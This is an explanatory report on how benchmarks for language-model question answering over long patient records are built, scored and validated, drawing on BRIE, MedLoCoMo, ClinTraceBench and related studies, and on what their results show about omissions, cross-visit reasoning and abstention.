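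Having the model that wrote a test also score it could add to the problem. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared how each of three models ranked on its own machine translation test with how it ranked on the other two models' tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 0.12 places higher on its own test when an independent program did the scoring, and 0.26 places higher when Gemini did the scoring. Claude Opus 4's advantage grew from 0.09 to 0.55 places when it scored its own test.

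The bias in translation was strongest for languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models write repetitive text. It may be smaller for questions about English medical notes. Cahoon and colleagues also used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to score the answers, but Gemini comes from the same company as the model that wrote them, and nobody has measured whether that matters here.

BRIE's results do not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from writing the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher fact recall, so any advantage was not enough to put Gemini first on that measure. But Gemini had the highest fact precision, the share of an answer's facts that are in the reference. That could mean that Gemini gives more focused answers, or that its answers contain about as much detail as the references it wrote.

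One solution is to leave the model that wrote the questions out of the ranking. Another is to have several models write them. Yuan and colleagues had models reword one another's questions and compare their answers before choosing a reference answer, then gave more weight to the tests that seemed least biased. The average correlation across their experiments between scores on the generated tests and scores on tests written by people rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

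Kweon and colleagues faced a more extreme version of the problem, since GPT-4 drafted the questions for EHRNoteQA, took the test and scored the answers. As a check, they had clinicians grade models' answers to a separate set of questions written by other clinicians. The resulting ranking of the models was similar to the one from EHRNoteQA, with a correlation of 0.78. A team using BRIE could do the same with a few dozen questions from its own doctors.

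### Whose questions are they?

Another objection is that BRIE's questions depend on what the admitting doctor thought was relevant. If the doctor who admits the woman with a bleeding ulcer writes nothing about past antibiotics, Gemini is less likely to write a question about them. The test would then leave out questions about things the doctor overlooked, where a model could be especially useful.

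Cahoon and colleagues used the admission note because it records what a doctor wanted to know about a real patient at a particular time. The physicians' ratings suggest that this mostly worked. MedAlign's clinicians could instead ask anything, but a quarter of the general instructions had no suitable patient. For *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, doctors read a discharge summary as if they were taking over the patient's care and wrote down each question they had, along with the passage that prompted it. These questions fit the patient, but they depend on what someone chose to put in the summary.

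A team could add questions that do not start from the admission note. For example, a pharmacist could write a standard set of questions about past antibiotics, allergies and side effects, to be used for every patient. Some patients' records would not contain the answers to some of these questions, so the set would also test whether models abstain.

BRIE's questions are also limited to hospital admissions. A family doctor or an outpatient clinic would ask different things. BRIE tests only whether a model can find and combine information, while about a third of MedAlign's instructions were for something else, such as a care plan or a risk score.

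Gemini wrote a detailed question first and then a shorter, more natural version, but both have the same reference answer, which may contain more than the shorter question asks for. "Did her *H. pylori* clear?" could reasonably get a one-word reply, while the reference might list the drugs, the dates and the test result. To address this, Cahoon and colleagues added alternative reference answers for a sample of questions.

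### One hospital system, and who can use the data

All of BRIE's notes come from Stanford's hospitals, as do MedAlign's. Other hospitals use different templates, abbreviations and types of notes, so a model could do better or worse there. The 508 questions cover only 68 patients, so a few unusual records could affect the results more than one would expect from the number of questions.

Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that BRIE needs testing at other institutions. They have published their code, so another hospital can generate questions from its own notes without sending the notes to Stanford. Its doctors should still check a sample of the questions, because the Stanford physicians have not checked how well Gemini handles that hospital's records.

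Other teams can also apply to use Stanford's MedAlign data, which is free for non-commercial use, according to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025). The terms are much like those planned for BRIE. The released version has 275 patients and 46,252 notes, while the original paper describes 276 patients and 37,264 notes, so anyone reporting a score should say which version they used.

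Access to BRIE will be limited to "clinical AI evaluation". A team should confirm that the data are available before planning a study around them, and read the agreement before sending any notes to a hosted model.

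## Scoring the answers and checking that document length causes the errors

Once a team has the questions and reference answers, it has to score each reply. It then has to check whether document length caused the errors, because a model can do badly on a long record for other reasons. The model may lack the medical knowledge, the reference answer may be wrong, or the question may be hard to answer even from a single page.

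### Fact recall and fact precision

A free-text answer is often partly right, so Cahoon and colleagues score BRIE one fact at a time. Software splits the reference answer and the model's answer into short statements, and the model judge compares the two lists. This gives two scores:

- Fact recall = reference facts that the answer contains ÷ all reference facts
- Fact precision = facts in the answer that the reference contains ÷ all facts in the answer

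Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotics the woman with *H. pylori* has taken, and why. The reference answer has five facts: she took amoxicillin in 2022, she took clarithromycin in 2022, the infection persisted, she took metronidazole in 2026, and the metronidazole was for a tooth infection. A model's answer has nine facts. Four match the reference, and only the reason for the metronidazole is missing. The other five are her age, the acid-suppressing drug, the return of her stomach pain, her visit to an allergy clinic, and the clinic's finding that she is not allergic to penicillin. Recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and precision is 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44.

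Everything in the answer is true, despite its low precision score. Low precision usually means that an answer contains more than the reference does, which may annoy a busy doctor without misleading anyone. In a sample of 50 BRIE questions, Cahoon and colleagues found support in the record for 99.2% of the facts in models' answers. However, a fact passed this check if any note supported it, so the woman's disproved penicillin allergy would pass because old notes still mention it.

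The recall score is high even though the missing fact is arguably the most important one. Without it, a doctor might wrongly count metronidazole as a second failed treatment. Recall would also be 0.80 if the model had left out the amoxicillin instead. BRIE's reference answers have a median of five supporting facts, so a single omission typically lowers recall by about 0.2, however serious it is. Cahoon and colleagues list this lack of weighting among BRIE's limitations.

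Some benchmarks combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the woman's answer, F1 is 0.57. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a model leaves things out or says too much.

### Giving serious facts more weight

Synthetic Hospital gives each diagnosis a weight of 1 (routine), 2 (moderate) or 3 (critical). For Patient 1973, the perforated appendix with septic shock has a weight of 2, the hyperosmolar crisis 2, and the respiratory failure 3, for a total of 7. A model that misses only the respiratory failure has a weighted recall of 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. One that misses only the perforated appendix gets 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. Without weights, both would score 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

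Park and colleagues then combine weighted recall with ordinary precision using the F1 formula. If neither model lists a wrong diagnosis, precision is 1 and the final scores are 0.73 and 0.83.

These weights depend on diagnosis codes, which can produce odd results. Sepsis is on Synthetic Hospital's list of critical conditions, but this patient's septic shock gets a weight of only 2 because it is coded as appendicitis. The scoring also compares only the first three characters of each code. The hyperosmolar crisis is coded E11.01 and ordinary type 2 diabetes E11.9, so a model that lists only the man's long-standing diabetes would apparently get credit for spotting the crisis. Park and colleagues intended extra diagnoses from the chart to have no effect on the score, but here the diabetes diagnosis seems to raise it.

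Clinicians can instead judge how serious each mistake is after the test. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* did this for 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The most accurate of 14 models, Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024), got 95.3% right. A clinical review found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers, which is more than half of the 4.7% it got wrong. This method is practical when a model is usually right, because clinicians have to read only the wrong answers.

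### Checking a model judge against people

A model judge makes mistakes, so a team has to compare the judge's decisions with people's. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 60 replies from across the models and input methods. One annotator marked ten of them, and the team used these to improve the judge's instructions. Two clinical informatics annotators then marked the other 50 independently. The two groups need to be separate because a judge will seem more accurate than it is on the replies used to improve its instructions.

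The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 75% of reference facts as present. They would agree on 62.5% of facts by chance (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 = 0.6.

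BRIE's judge also compares pairs of replies and picks the more complete, relevant and concise one. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a changed verdict counts as a tie. Two physicians checked 50 of these comparisons.

| Decision | Judge and first person | Judge and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain this reference fact? (recall) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
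| Does the reference contain this fact from the answer? (precision) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Which reply is more complete? | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Which reply is more relevant? | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Which reply is more concise? | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on individual facts almost as well as they agreed with each other. It was much less reliable on relevance, where its agreement with one physician was barely above chance. The physicians also disagreed with each other about relevance, so a better judge might not help. These relevance scores are not strong enough evidence to claim that one model gives more relevant answers than another.

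Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. BRIE's judge has fairly lenient instructions, which let it match two events dated up to about two weeks apart and treat a mention of a medical visit as covering the medicines given during it. Read literally, the second rule could give a model credit for drugs it never named. If the judge is equally lenient with every model, recall will be too high but the models' ranking will not change, whereas the ranking could also change if the judge favours models that write vaguely.

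Dividing fifty replies among 38 combinations of model and input method gives only one or two replies per combination, too few to detect this kind of favouritism. A team that wants to compare two models closely should have clinicians mark a few dozen replies from each, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the average scores with the judge's.

The choice of scoring method can also change which model ranks first. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, the judge was Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024), which was also one of the four models under test. On EHRNoteQA's free-text questions, when the models were given all of a patient's notes, the judge scored QwQ 32B (March 2025) above itself for correctness, by 75.5 to 67.9 out of 100. But a stricter automatic measure, which estimates whether the answer and the reference logically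 match, put Qwen2.5 ahead by 55.3 to 47.1. QwQ tended to add details that were compatible with the reference, which the stricter measure penalised but the judge did not.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The question "How was her *H. pylori* treated?" could be about the latest course of treatment or all of them, so a model can lose marks for answering one reasonable reading when the reference answer is based on the other.

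Cahoon and colleagues measured this effect on 100 BRIE questions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested eight to ten other readings that differed in time period, topic or level of detail. It then wrote answers to them from the patient's facts, and a filter kept two to five. Four physicians decided which readings were reasonable and corrected the answers. They accepted at least one other reading for 87 of the 100 questions.

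Cahoon and colleagues then rescored the models' replies to those 87 questions against every accepted answer and kept the best score for each reply. Average recall rose by 0.12 and average precision by 0.14. The strongest and weakest combinations kept their ranks, but Kimi K2.6 with the latest 180,000 tokens of notes moved from tenth to fourth on recall.

The gain of 0.12 probably overestimates how much marking against a single answer lowers models' scores. The original reference was still among the options, so keeping the best score could never lower a result. Some of the new readings also need only one fact, which is easier to get fully right. If the doctor wanted the whole history of the woman's treatment, a reply that names only the latest drug should not get full marks just because someone else might have wanted only that.

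The paper also reports the gain in recall as a relative improvement of 31.4%, but the absolute gain of 0.12 is safer to quote. A rise of 0.12 is 31.4% of about 0.38, but average recall across the 38 combinations was 0.69, which would make the gain about 17%. The paper does not explain the difference. The 87 questions could have been unusually hard, or the researchers could have averaged the percentage gains of individual replies, which can be very large when a reply starts near zero. The main text also gives 0.28 as the lowest recall of any combination, but the lowest in the detailed results is 0.43.

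Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answer even when the meaning stays the same. The Finnish study asked each question in two equivalent ways. Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with the same meaning 97.3% of the time, but in 0.96% of all responses, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. Asking each question in two wordings takes little extra effort and can reveal that a correct answer was partly luck.

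### High scores that need no reading

Before trusting a score, a team should check what a very simple program would score on the same test. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) has 6,271 questions about dialogues based on 385 MIMIC-IV patients, and two of its nine tasks show why this check matters.

One task has 1,500 questions that the record cannot answer, so the right response is always that there is not enough information. A program that always abstains would score 100% without reading the record. Another task asks whether a record contradicts itself. The answer is yes for 455 of the 495 questions, so a program that always says yes would score 91.9%. None of the 32 combinations of model and input method beat that score. Wang and colleagues point out both problems and use these tasks only to compare systems with one another.

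Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", is a better measure for the yes-or-no task. A system that always answers yes scores about 0.48, because its F1 for "no" is zero. Systems that received the full dialogue averaged 0.695.

A test of abstention also needs answerable questions. A builder can ask about the woman's metronidazole once with the phone note in the record and once without it. A model should answer the first time and abstain the second, so one that always answers or always abstains gets only half the marks. The team should report the rates of unnecessary abstention and guessing separately, because the first error is annoying and the second is dangerous.

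The Finnish study included a baseline of this kind, a simple program that looked for particular strings of text, and it got 45.4% of the questions right. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (January 2025) got 50.4%, only 5 percentage points more than the text search.

Having clinicians take the test is also useful. Seven physicians did Synthetic Hospital's tasks for 13 patients. On summarising a record, they averaged 0.05 out of 1, while the ten models scored between 0.39 and 0.55. The models' summaries are unlikely to have been ten times as good. The reference lists up to 20 findings, and a doctor writing for a colleague would probably name the main problems and leave out most of the symptoms behind them. The models' instructions also included standard terms for findings in the record, which would help them name more of these findings. The score may still be useful for comparing models, but it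 is a poor measure of whether a doctor would want the summary.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In a pilot for Synthetic Hospital's diagnosis task, Mistral Large scored 0.58 with plain instructions and 0.70 with worked examples and suggested reasoning steps. GPT 5.3 scored 0.68 with plain instructions. Either model could look better if someone tuned the instructions only for that model. Park and colleagues avoided this by using one style of instructions per task for all ten models.

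### Counting patients as well as questions

Questions about the same patient are not independent. If a model misreads a date early in a patient's record, it may get several questions about that patient wrong. Twenty questions about one patient therefore provide less information than one question about each of 20 patients.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent questions that a test is worth:

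effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the average number per patient, and r is the correlation between results for the same patient. When r is 0, one result doesn't help predict another, and when it is 1, a model gets all of a patient's questions right or all of them wrong. The table uses an assumed r of 0.2. It includes RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports that *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* also used.

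| Test | Questions | Patients | Questions per patient | Effective number if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 400 | 20 | 20 | 83 |
| BRIE | 508 | 68 | 7.5 | 221 |
| Finnish study | 1,664 | 183 | 9.1 | 635 |
| RadQA | 3,509 | 80 | 43.9 | 367 |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | 962 | 1 | 962 |

For LongHealth, the calculation is 400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 400 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 83. RadQA has more than three times as many questions as EHRNoteQA but would provide less than half as much information, because it covers only 80 patients. When clinicians' time is limited, it is usually better to add patients than to write more questions about the same ones, although each new patient means another record to read.

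The r value of 0.2 is an assumption. A team should estimate r from its own results because r can vary by model and type of question. The formula works best when every patient has about the same number of questions.

Clustering widens the margin of error. For a model that scores 87% on LongHealth, the 95% margin would be about 3 percentage points if all 400 questions were independent, but about 7 points with an effective sample size of 83 questions. BRIE's margins would be about one and a half times as wide as those for 508 independent questions.

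Cahoon and colleagues calculated BRIE's published margins of error by resampling questions, which treats questions as independent even when they concern the same patient. Resampling patients is better. In each round, the evaluator draws at random 68 times from the 68 patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all the questions about the patients drawn. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin.

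Pooling the results of several models causes another problem. To compare questions about one event with cross-encounter questions, Cahoon and colleagues combined nine models' answers to 276 questions, giving 2,484 observations. A single badly worded question may therefore count as nine errors. The difference they found may well be real, but the statistical tests make it look far more certain than it is.

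### Why comparing short and long records is not enough

The obvious way to test whether length causes errors is to compare scores on short and long records. The Finnish study divided its questions into four equal groups by record length, from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Between the shortest and longest groups, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 96.3% to 94.7% for Qwen3 30B (July 2025).

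The study acknowledges that the four groups differed in their patients and questions as well as in length. People with long records have often had more treatments, recurrences and changes of plan, so questions about them may be harder even for someone looking at the right page. The declines are also small. With 416 questions in each group, Llama's decline of 2.6 points has a margin of error of almost 5 points if r is 0.2.

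A weaker model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. Its larger fall may not be due to length, even though all the models answered the same questions, because harder questions could also have lowered a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

BRIE has a similar limitation. When models received the most recent notes, they had lower recall on the 63 questions with some evidence more than 180,000 tokens back in the record than on the other 445. But the two groups contained different questions, and for some of the 63, the evidence was too old to be in the input.

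A team should therefore first check that the whole document reached the model. The accuracy of Llama-Poro-2 70B, a Finnish-language model, fell from 92.6% in the shortest group to 6.2% in the longest because the longest records exceeded its input limit. Length did cause these errors, but they don't show how well the model reads a long text that fits. The study's main results give this model's accuracy as 90.6%, but because of the same limit, that figure covers only 955 of the 1,664 questions. Anyone who saw only that figure could badly misjudge the model's accuracy on long records.

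### Controls that isolate length

A better test asks the same questions about the same patients and changes only what the model receives.

| What the model receives | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Whether the model can answer from memory, by guessing, or from clues in the question |
| The question and the passage it needs | Whether it can do the task without having to search |
| The needed passage with increasing amounts of other text | How much the added length costs |
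| The same text with the needed passage moved | Whether position matters |
| The same text with a fact changed | Whether it reads the text or relies on memory |

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* covers much of the first three rows. Four models answered questions from existing datasets with no notes, with only the notes that the dataset marks as relevant, with all of the patient's notes, and with all the notes except the relevant ones. These are the judge's correctness scores, out of 100, on EHRNoteQA's free-text questions:

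| Model | No notes | All except relevant notes | Relevant notes only | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 25.2 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B (medical) | 7.9 | 26.6 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.7 | 25.6 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.7 | 27.5 | 82.0 | 75.5 |

Qwen2.5 32B lost 24 points when given only the relevant notes, and about 8 more when the rest of the record was added. About three-quarters of the 32-point loss therefore had some cause other than length. A reader who saw only the last column might attribute the whole loss to length.

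EHRNoteQA's inputs were not very long, even with all notes included. They averaged about 9,000 tokens, and the longest was about 39,000. The same study also used EHR-DS-QA, whose inputs averaged 46,000 tokens and reached 131,000. On that dataset, the extra notes lowered the four models' scores by only about 2 to 4 points, but none scored above 65 even with just the relevant notes. The study attributes some of the low scores to noisy data and ambiguous reference answers, which shortening the input would not fix.

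### Giving the model no document

The no-notes test also shows how much a multiple-choice format can help. Without seeing any notes, the four models got 51% to 59% right on EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice version, compared with 20% expected from guessing among five options. EHRNoteQA interprets this as a sign of memorisation.

Clues in the answer options are a more likely explanation than memorization. Qwen2.5 32B scored 58.3% on multiple choice without notes but only 0.7 out of 100 when it had to write its own answers. If it had memorized these patients' notes, it should have scored higher on the written answers. The notes also come from a restricted dataset, so they are less likely to be in its training data.

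The multiple-choice format also hid the drop in accuracy with longer input. When Qwen2.5 32B received all the notes instead of just the relevant ones, its free-text score fell by 8 points, but its multiple-choice score rose slightly, from 90.3% to 91.0%. Seeing the right answer among the options may make it much easier for the model to find the matching passage.

On RadQA, the judge gave Qwen2.5 7B a score of 39 without notes, compared with 4 for the 32B version. The study concludes that smaller models memorise more. The small model may instead have guessed while the large one abstained. Radiology reports are often normal, so guessing would sometimes work. A team can separate the two explanations by counting how often each model abstains.

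Testing models without the document is especially important when the test is built from public text, such as guidelines or exam questions, because models are much more likely to have seen that text in training. A builder can remove the questions that models answer correctly without the document, or report the score on them separately. Removing them can make the test harder than a doctor's real questions, because some may be good questions that happen to have predictable answers.

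New material is the other main protection against contamination. Cahoon and colleagues drew BRIE's patients from a part of Stanford's data that researchers reserve for testing and do not use for training. The questions about 2026 admissions add a further check, because a future model that does much better on the original questions than on new ones of similar difficulty may have seen the originals in training.

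### Adding text to the same question

To measure the effect of length, the team starts with the passage needed to answer the question and adds text in steps, perhaps to 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The question, reference answer and passage stay the same.

The added text can come from the rest of the woman's own record or from an unrelated patient's notes. Her own record contains old copies of her false allergy and other mentions of antibiotics, so it makes the question more confusing as well as longer. An unrelated patient's notes add length with less confusion, although a model may mix up the two people, which LongHealth's second task tests. Running both versions shows whether the problem is the amount of text or the misleading parts of it. The added text must not contain the answer. In EHRNoteQA's table of scores, models did much better with only the supposedly irrelevant notes than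 with none, so some of those notes must have contained useful information.

The team should compare the results question by question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with the passage alone and with 200,000 tokens of added text. It gets 12 right only with the short version and 4 right only with the long one, for a net loss of 8 points. The other 84 questions have the same result both times, so they don't show whether added length helps or hurts. If length had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The loss could therefore be due to chance, and the team would need more questions, preferably about more patients.

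Shortening the input is another way to test whether length causes errors. On EHRNoteQA records of more than 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 32B scored 62.5 with all the notes, 74.2 with only the relevant ones, and 73.5 with the top 15 passages from a search. These scores are consistent with extra text causing some of the model's errors. But 73.5 was the best score among six retrieval settings, and the worst was 60.4, lower than with all the notes.

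Retrieval can also remove text that the model needs. A model sorted 185 EHRNoteQA questions about these longer records by question type. On questions about changes over time, answers from the full record were better 54% of the time and those from retrieved passages 37%. On questions about topics such as discharge instructions or mental state, answers from retrieved passages were better 62% of the time and those from the full record 28%. A higher score after retrieval therefore suggests that length was a problem, but a lower score does not rule this out.

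### Moving the evidence and changing the facts

A model may find a fact at the end of a long input but miss the same fact in the middle. To test this, a builder can put the woman's phone note at the beginning, then the middle, then the end of the input, and leave everything else unchanged. MedOdyssey does this with its planted facts. Each note in a patient record must keep its original date, or moving it would also change the medical history. The instructions should also state that the notes may be out of order.

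Changing a fact in the document tests whether the model is using it. With a guideline, the builder might replace levofloxacin with a different antibiotic in the recommendation for patients who have already taken clarithromycin and metronidazole. A model that still answers "levofloxacin" is probably relying on what it learned in training. With a record, the builder might change the dentist's prescription from metronidazole to amoxicillin. The builder has to change every copy of that fact, or the record will contradict itself and the test will be unreliable.

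Wang and colleagues used a related method in ClinTraceBench. For selected pairs of a finding and a diagnosis, they either inserted a sentence in which a physician linked the two or left it out, and then asked the model about the link. They could add the sentence before or after software summarised the dialogue. If they added it before and the answer was still wrong, they could check whether the summary had dropped the sentence or the model had overlooked it.

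The changed fact should be medically plausible. If a test builder multiplies a dose by ten, a careful model may point out the apparent mistake and give the usual dose, and the scorer will mark it wrong even though many doctors would prefer that answer. It is safer to replace one acceptable drug or dose with another and ask what this document recommends.

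## Where models fail on long patient records

On long patient records, language models rarely make claims that the record does not support. Their most common error is leaving out relevant facts, particularly when an answer depends on several visits. Many also answer questions whose answers are not in the record. Most of the evidence comes from four tests published between July and September 2026, and most of the models tested now have successors.

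| Test | Published | What the model reads | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIE | September 2026 | Real notes from Stanford | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MedLoCoMo | July 2026 | Dialogues that a model wrote from MIMIC-IV notes | GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 27B |
| ClinTraceBench | September 2026 | Dialogues that a model wrote from MIMIC-IV data | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
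| Synthetic Hospital | September 2026 | Records of invented patients | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1, Kimi 2.5 |

### How the two dialogue tests work

Qwen3-235B wrote both MedLoCoMo's conversations and the questions about them. Each admission has two questions that can be answered from its conversation and one that can't. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question: why did doctors stop a patient's Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a procedure? The reference answer is "Risk of bleeding from the tube site."

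The cross-encounter questions are about how a condition progressed, how admissions differed, or how often something happened. Each answerable question requires evidence from at least two admissions. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reports 17,892 questions in all. People checked about 300 of them and found no errors.

For ClinTraceBench, Wang and colleagues chose 400 patients, 100 each with diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and coronary artery disease. They took dates, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and drugs from MIMIC-IV, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned most of these into conversations covering several visits. Software compared the conversations with the data and rejected 15 patients. A program worked out the reference answers from the data, and Sonnet put the questions into words. Human reviewers agreed with 98.9% of what they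 checked.

Neither test gives the model a real clinical note. MedLoCoMo's conversations draw on discharge summaries, but ClinTraceBench's come only from structured data, so they contain none of the doctors' original wording. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to real records.

### Leaving facts out

Cahoon and colleagues filled each model's context window with the patient's most recent notes and asked it BRIE's questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest fact recall, 0.78, but still left out about one fact per question. Three open models (Kimi K2.6 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) scored about 0.74, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.73 and GPT 5.4 at 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.43.

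False statements were much rarer. The record supported 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers. That rate applies to questions the record can answer, and models make up more when the answer is missing from the record.

One question in BRIE was about the history of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) in a patient who came to hospital with pain in the upper abdomen. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported two episodes linked to alcohol, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Those admissions suggest that the pain may have another cause. A doctor who read Gemini's answer would see only confirmed pancreatitis and might assume that it had come back.

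Cahoon and colleagues argue that omissions may be more dangerous than hallucinations because they are harder to notice. But some of the omissions in BRIE are harmless, because many of its questions have more than one reasonable answer.

Synthetic Hospital shows the same imbalance. When models summarised a patient's record, they left out between 45% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 62% (Gemma 3 27B) of the reference findings, but less than 1% of what they wrote was unsupported. The omission rates overstate the problem, because the reference includes findings that a doctor would leave out.

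Newer models seem to have the same weakness, since the best scores on the MLCR leaderboard in late November 2026 were far higher for accuracy than for completeness.

In BRIE, omissions also depended on the topic. With recent notes as input, average recall was 0.76 for questions about imaging and diagnostic tests, but 0.67 for questions about how a disease had progressed. A scan usually has one report, while the course of a disease is spread over many notes.

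### Connecting several visits

BRIE has 276 questions about single events and 232 cross-encounter questions. With recent notes as input, average recall was 0.12 lower on the cross-encounter questions.

One of these involved a stem cell transplant patient with a worsening facial rash, which doctors feared was widespread shingles. The question was about earlier rashes and their treatment. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed to mention that clotrimazole and metronidazole had helped before. They also missed that the patient's chronic rash varied with the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. GPT 5.4 did not connect the drug with the rash at all. These details would have helped a doctor tell the old rash from a new infection.

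The drop was much larger in MedLoCoMo. A model judge marked each answer right or wrong. The last column shows how often models abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | One admission | Cross-encounter | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4% | 39.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.8% | 31.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 23.8% | 53.0% |
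| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 37.2% | 12.9% | 64.6% |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 27.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

Every model did worse on cross-encounter questions. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than Gemma 3 on both kinds of answerable question.

The size of GPT-5.1's drop is less certain because part of the difference from BRIE probably comes from scoring. BRIE gives partial credit, while MedLoCoMo's judge may mark an answer wrong if it misses one fact. A model that finds each fact independently 80% of the time will find both of two facts 64% of the time and all of five 33% of the time.

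Models that abstain more often may also abstain on cross-encounter questions they could have answered. This might explain why Qwen3.5 27B scored lower on cross-encounter questions than the 9B version, which abstained correctly far less often.

The choice of judge may matter too. Akinrele and colleagues tested four small models on 1,000 MedLoCoMo questions, with Gemma 4 26B as the judge. With the full history, GLM-4 9B correctly answered 77% of single-admission questions and 54% of cross-encounter questions. This older and much smaller model is unlikely to be better than GPT-5.1 at connecting admissions, so its higher score is probably due to the judge, the instructions or the sample of questions. The evidence that cross-encounter questions are harder is strong, but the 39.9% figure may not mean much outside the original experiment.

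ClinTraceBench tests finding one value separately from comparing several. Given the full dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a single laboratory value correctly 84% of the time. When asked how, and by how much, a value had changed over two to five visits, it was right only 47% of the time. It could usually find a single value, so the difficulty probably lay in collecting and comparing several.

Dates can cause similar trouble. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the MIMIC-IV records of 335 patients, who had about 20 hospital stays each. Recent models used explicit dates well but struggled to work out dates that the record only implied. For the woman with *H. pylori*, a model might use "metronidazole, 4 March 2026" correctly but fail to work out when she finished the antibiotic from a note saying that it was the week before her dental check-up.

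### Missing old evidence

For 63 of BRIE's questions, some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. Average recall on these questions was 0.16 lower than on the others when models received as many recent notes as their windows could hold, and 0.25 lower when they received at most 180,000 tokens.

GPT 5.4, for example, could not describe the plan doctors made when a patient first developed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), because the note was too old to fit in its context window. Recall did not fall significantly when software searched the whole record and gave the model selected passages. This suggests the cut-off caused much of the loss, although 63 questions are too few to rule out a smaller effect of distance.

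Most of BRIE's questions do not need such old notes. In half of them, the oldest evidence was within about 38,000 tokens of the admission. This is partly because Cahoon and colleagues counted from the most recent mention of each fact, and doctors often copy old facts forward. A fact that nobody copied, such as the woman's metronidazole, which appears only in one phone note, is easier to miss.

Akinrele and colleagues found a steeper decline in accuracy when they gave models only about 7,000 tokens of recent MedLoCoMo conversations. Qwen3 8B answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence was no more than two admissions back, but only 36% when it was at least 21 admissions back. The other three models' accuracy also fell sharply.

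Surprisingly, the four models still answered between 32% and 54% of those distant questions correctly. By the study's estimate of token counts, 7,000 tokens hold about six conversations, so they should not have included evidence from 21 admissions ago. Later conversations may have repeated some facts, and the models could also have guessed. For example, anyone with medical knowledge might guess that doctors stopped a blood thinner because of bleeding. A MedLoCoMo score therefore probably overstates how much a model found in the history.

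In ClinTraceBench, models were also 13 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the longest quarter of patient histories than on the shortest quarter. Wang and colleagues point out that patients with longer histories were sicker, so length may not be the cause.

### Answering when the record has no answer

MedLoCoMo's unanswerable questions sound plausible but have no support in the history. One about the woman with *H. pylori* might be, "Why did her doctors stop levofloxacin?", even though she never took it. ClinTraceBench's unanswerable questions are about laboratory results or medication details that the dialogue does not contain.

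The best models abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions in both tests, but rates varied much more on MedLoCoMo. On that test, Qwen3.5 27B abstained on 92% and GPT-5.1 on 90%, while two medical models abstained on none. On ClinTraceBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 91% when it had the full dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 75%, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 70% each. The tests had no models in common, so these rates do not show which set of questions was harder.

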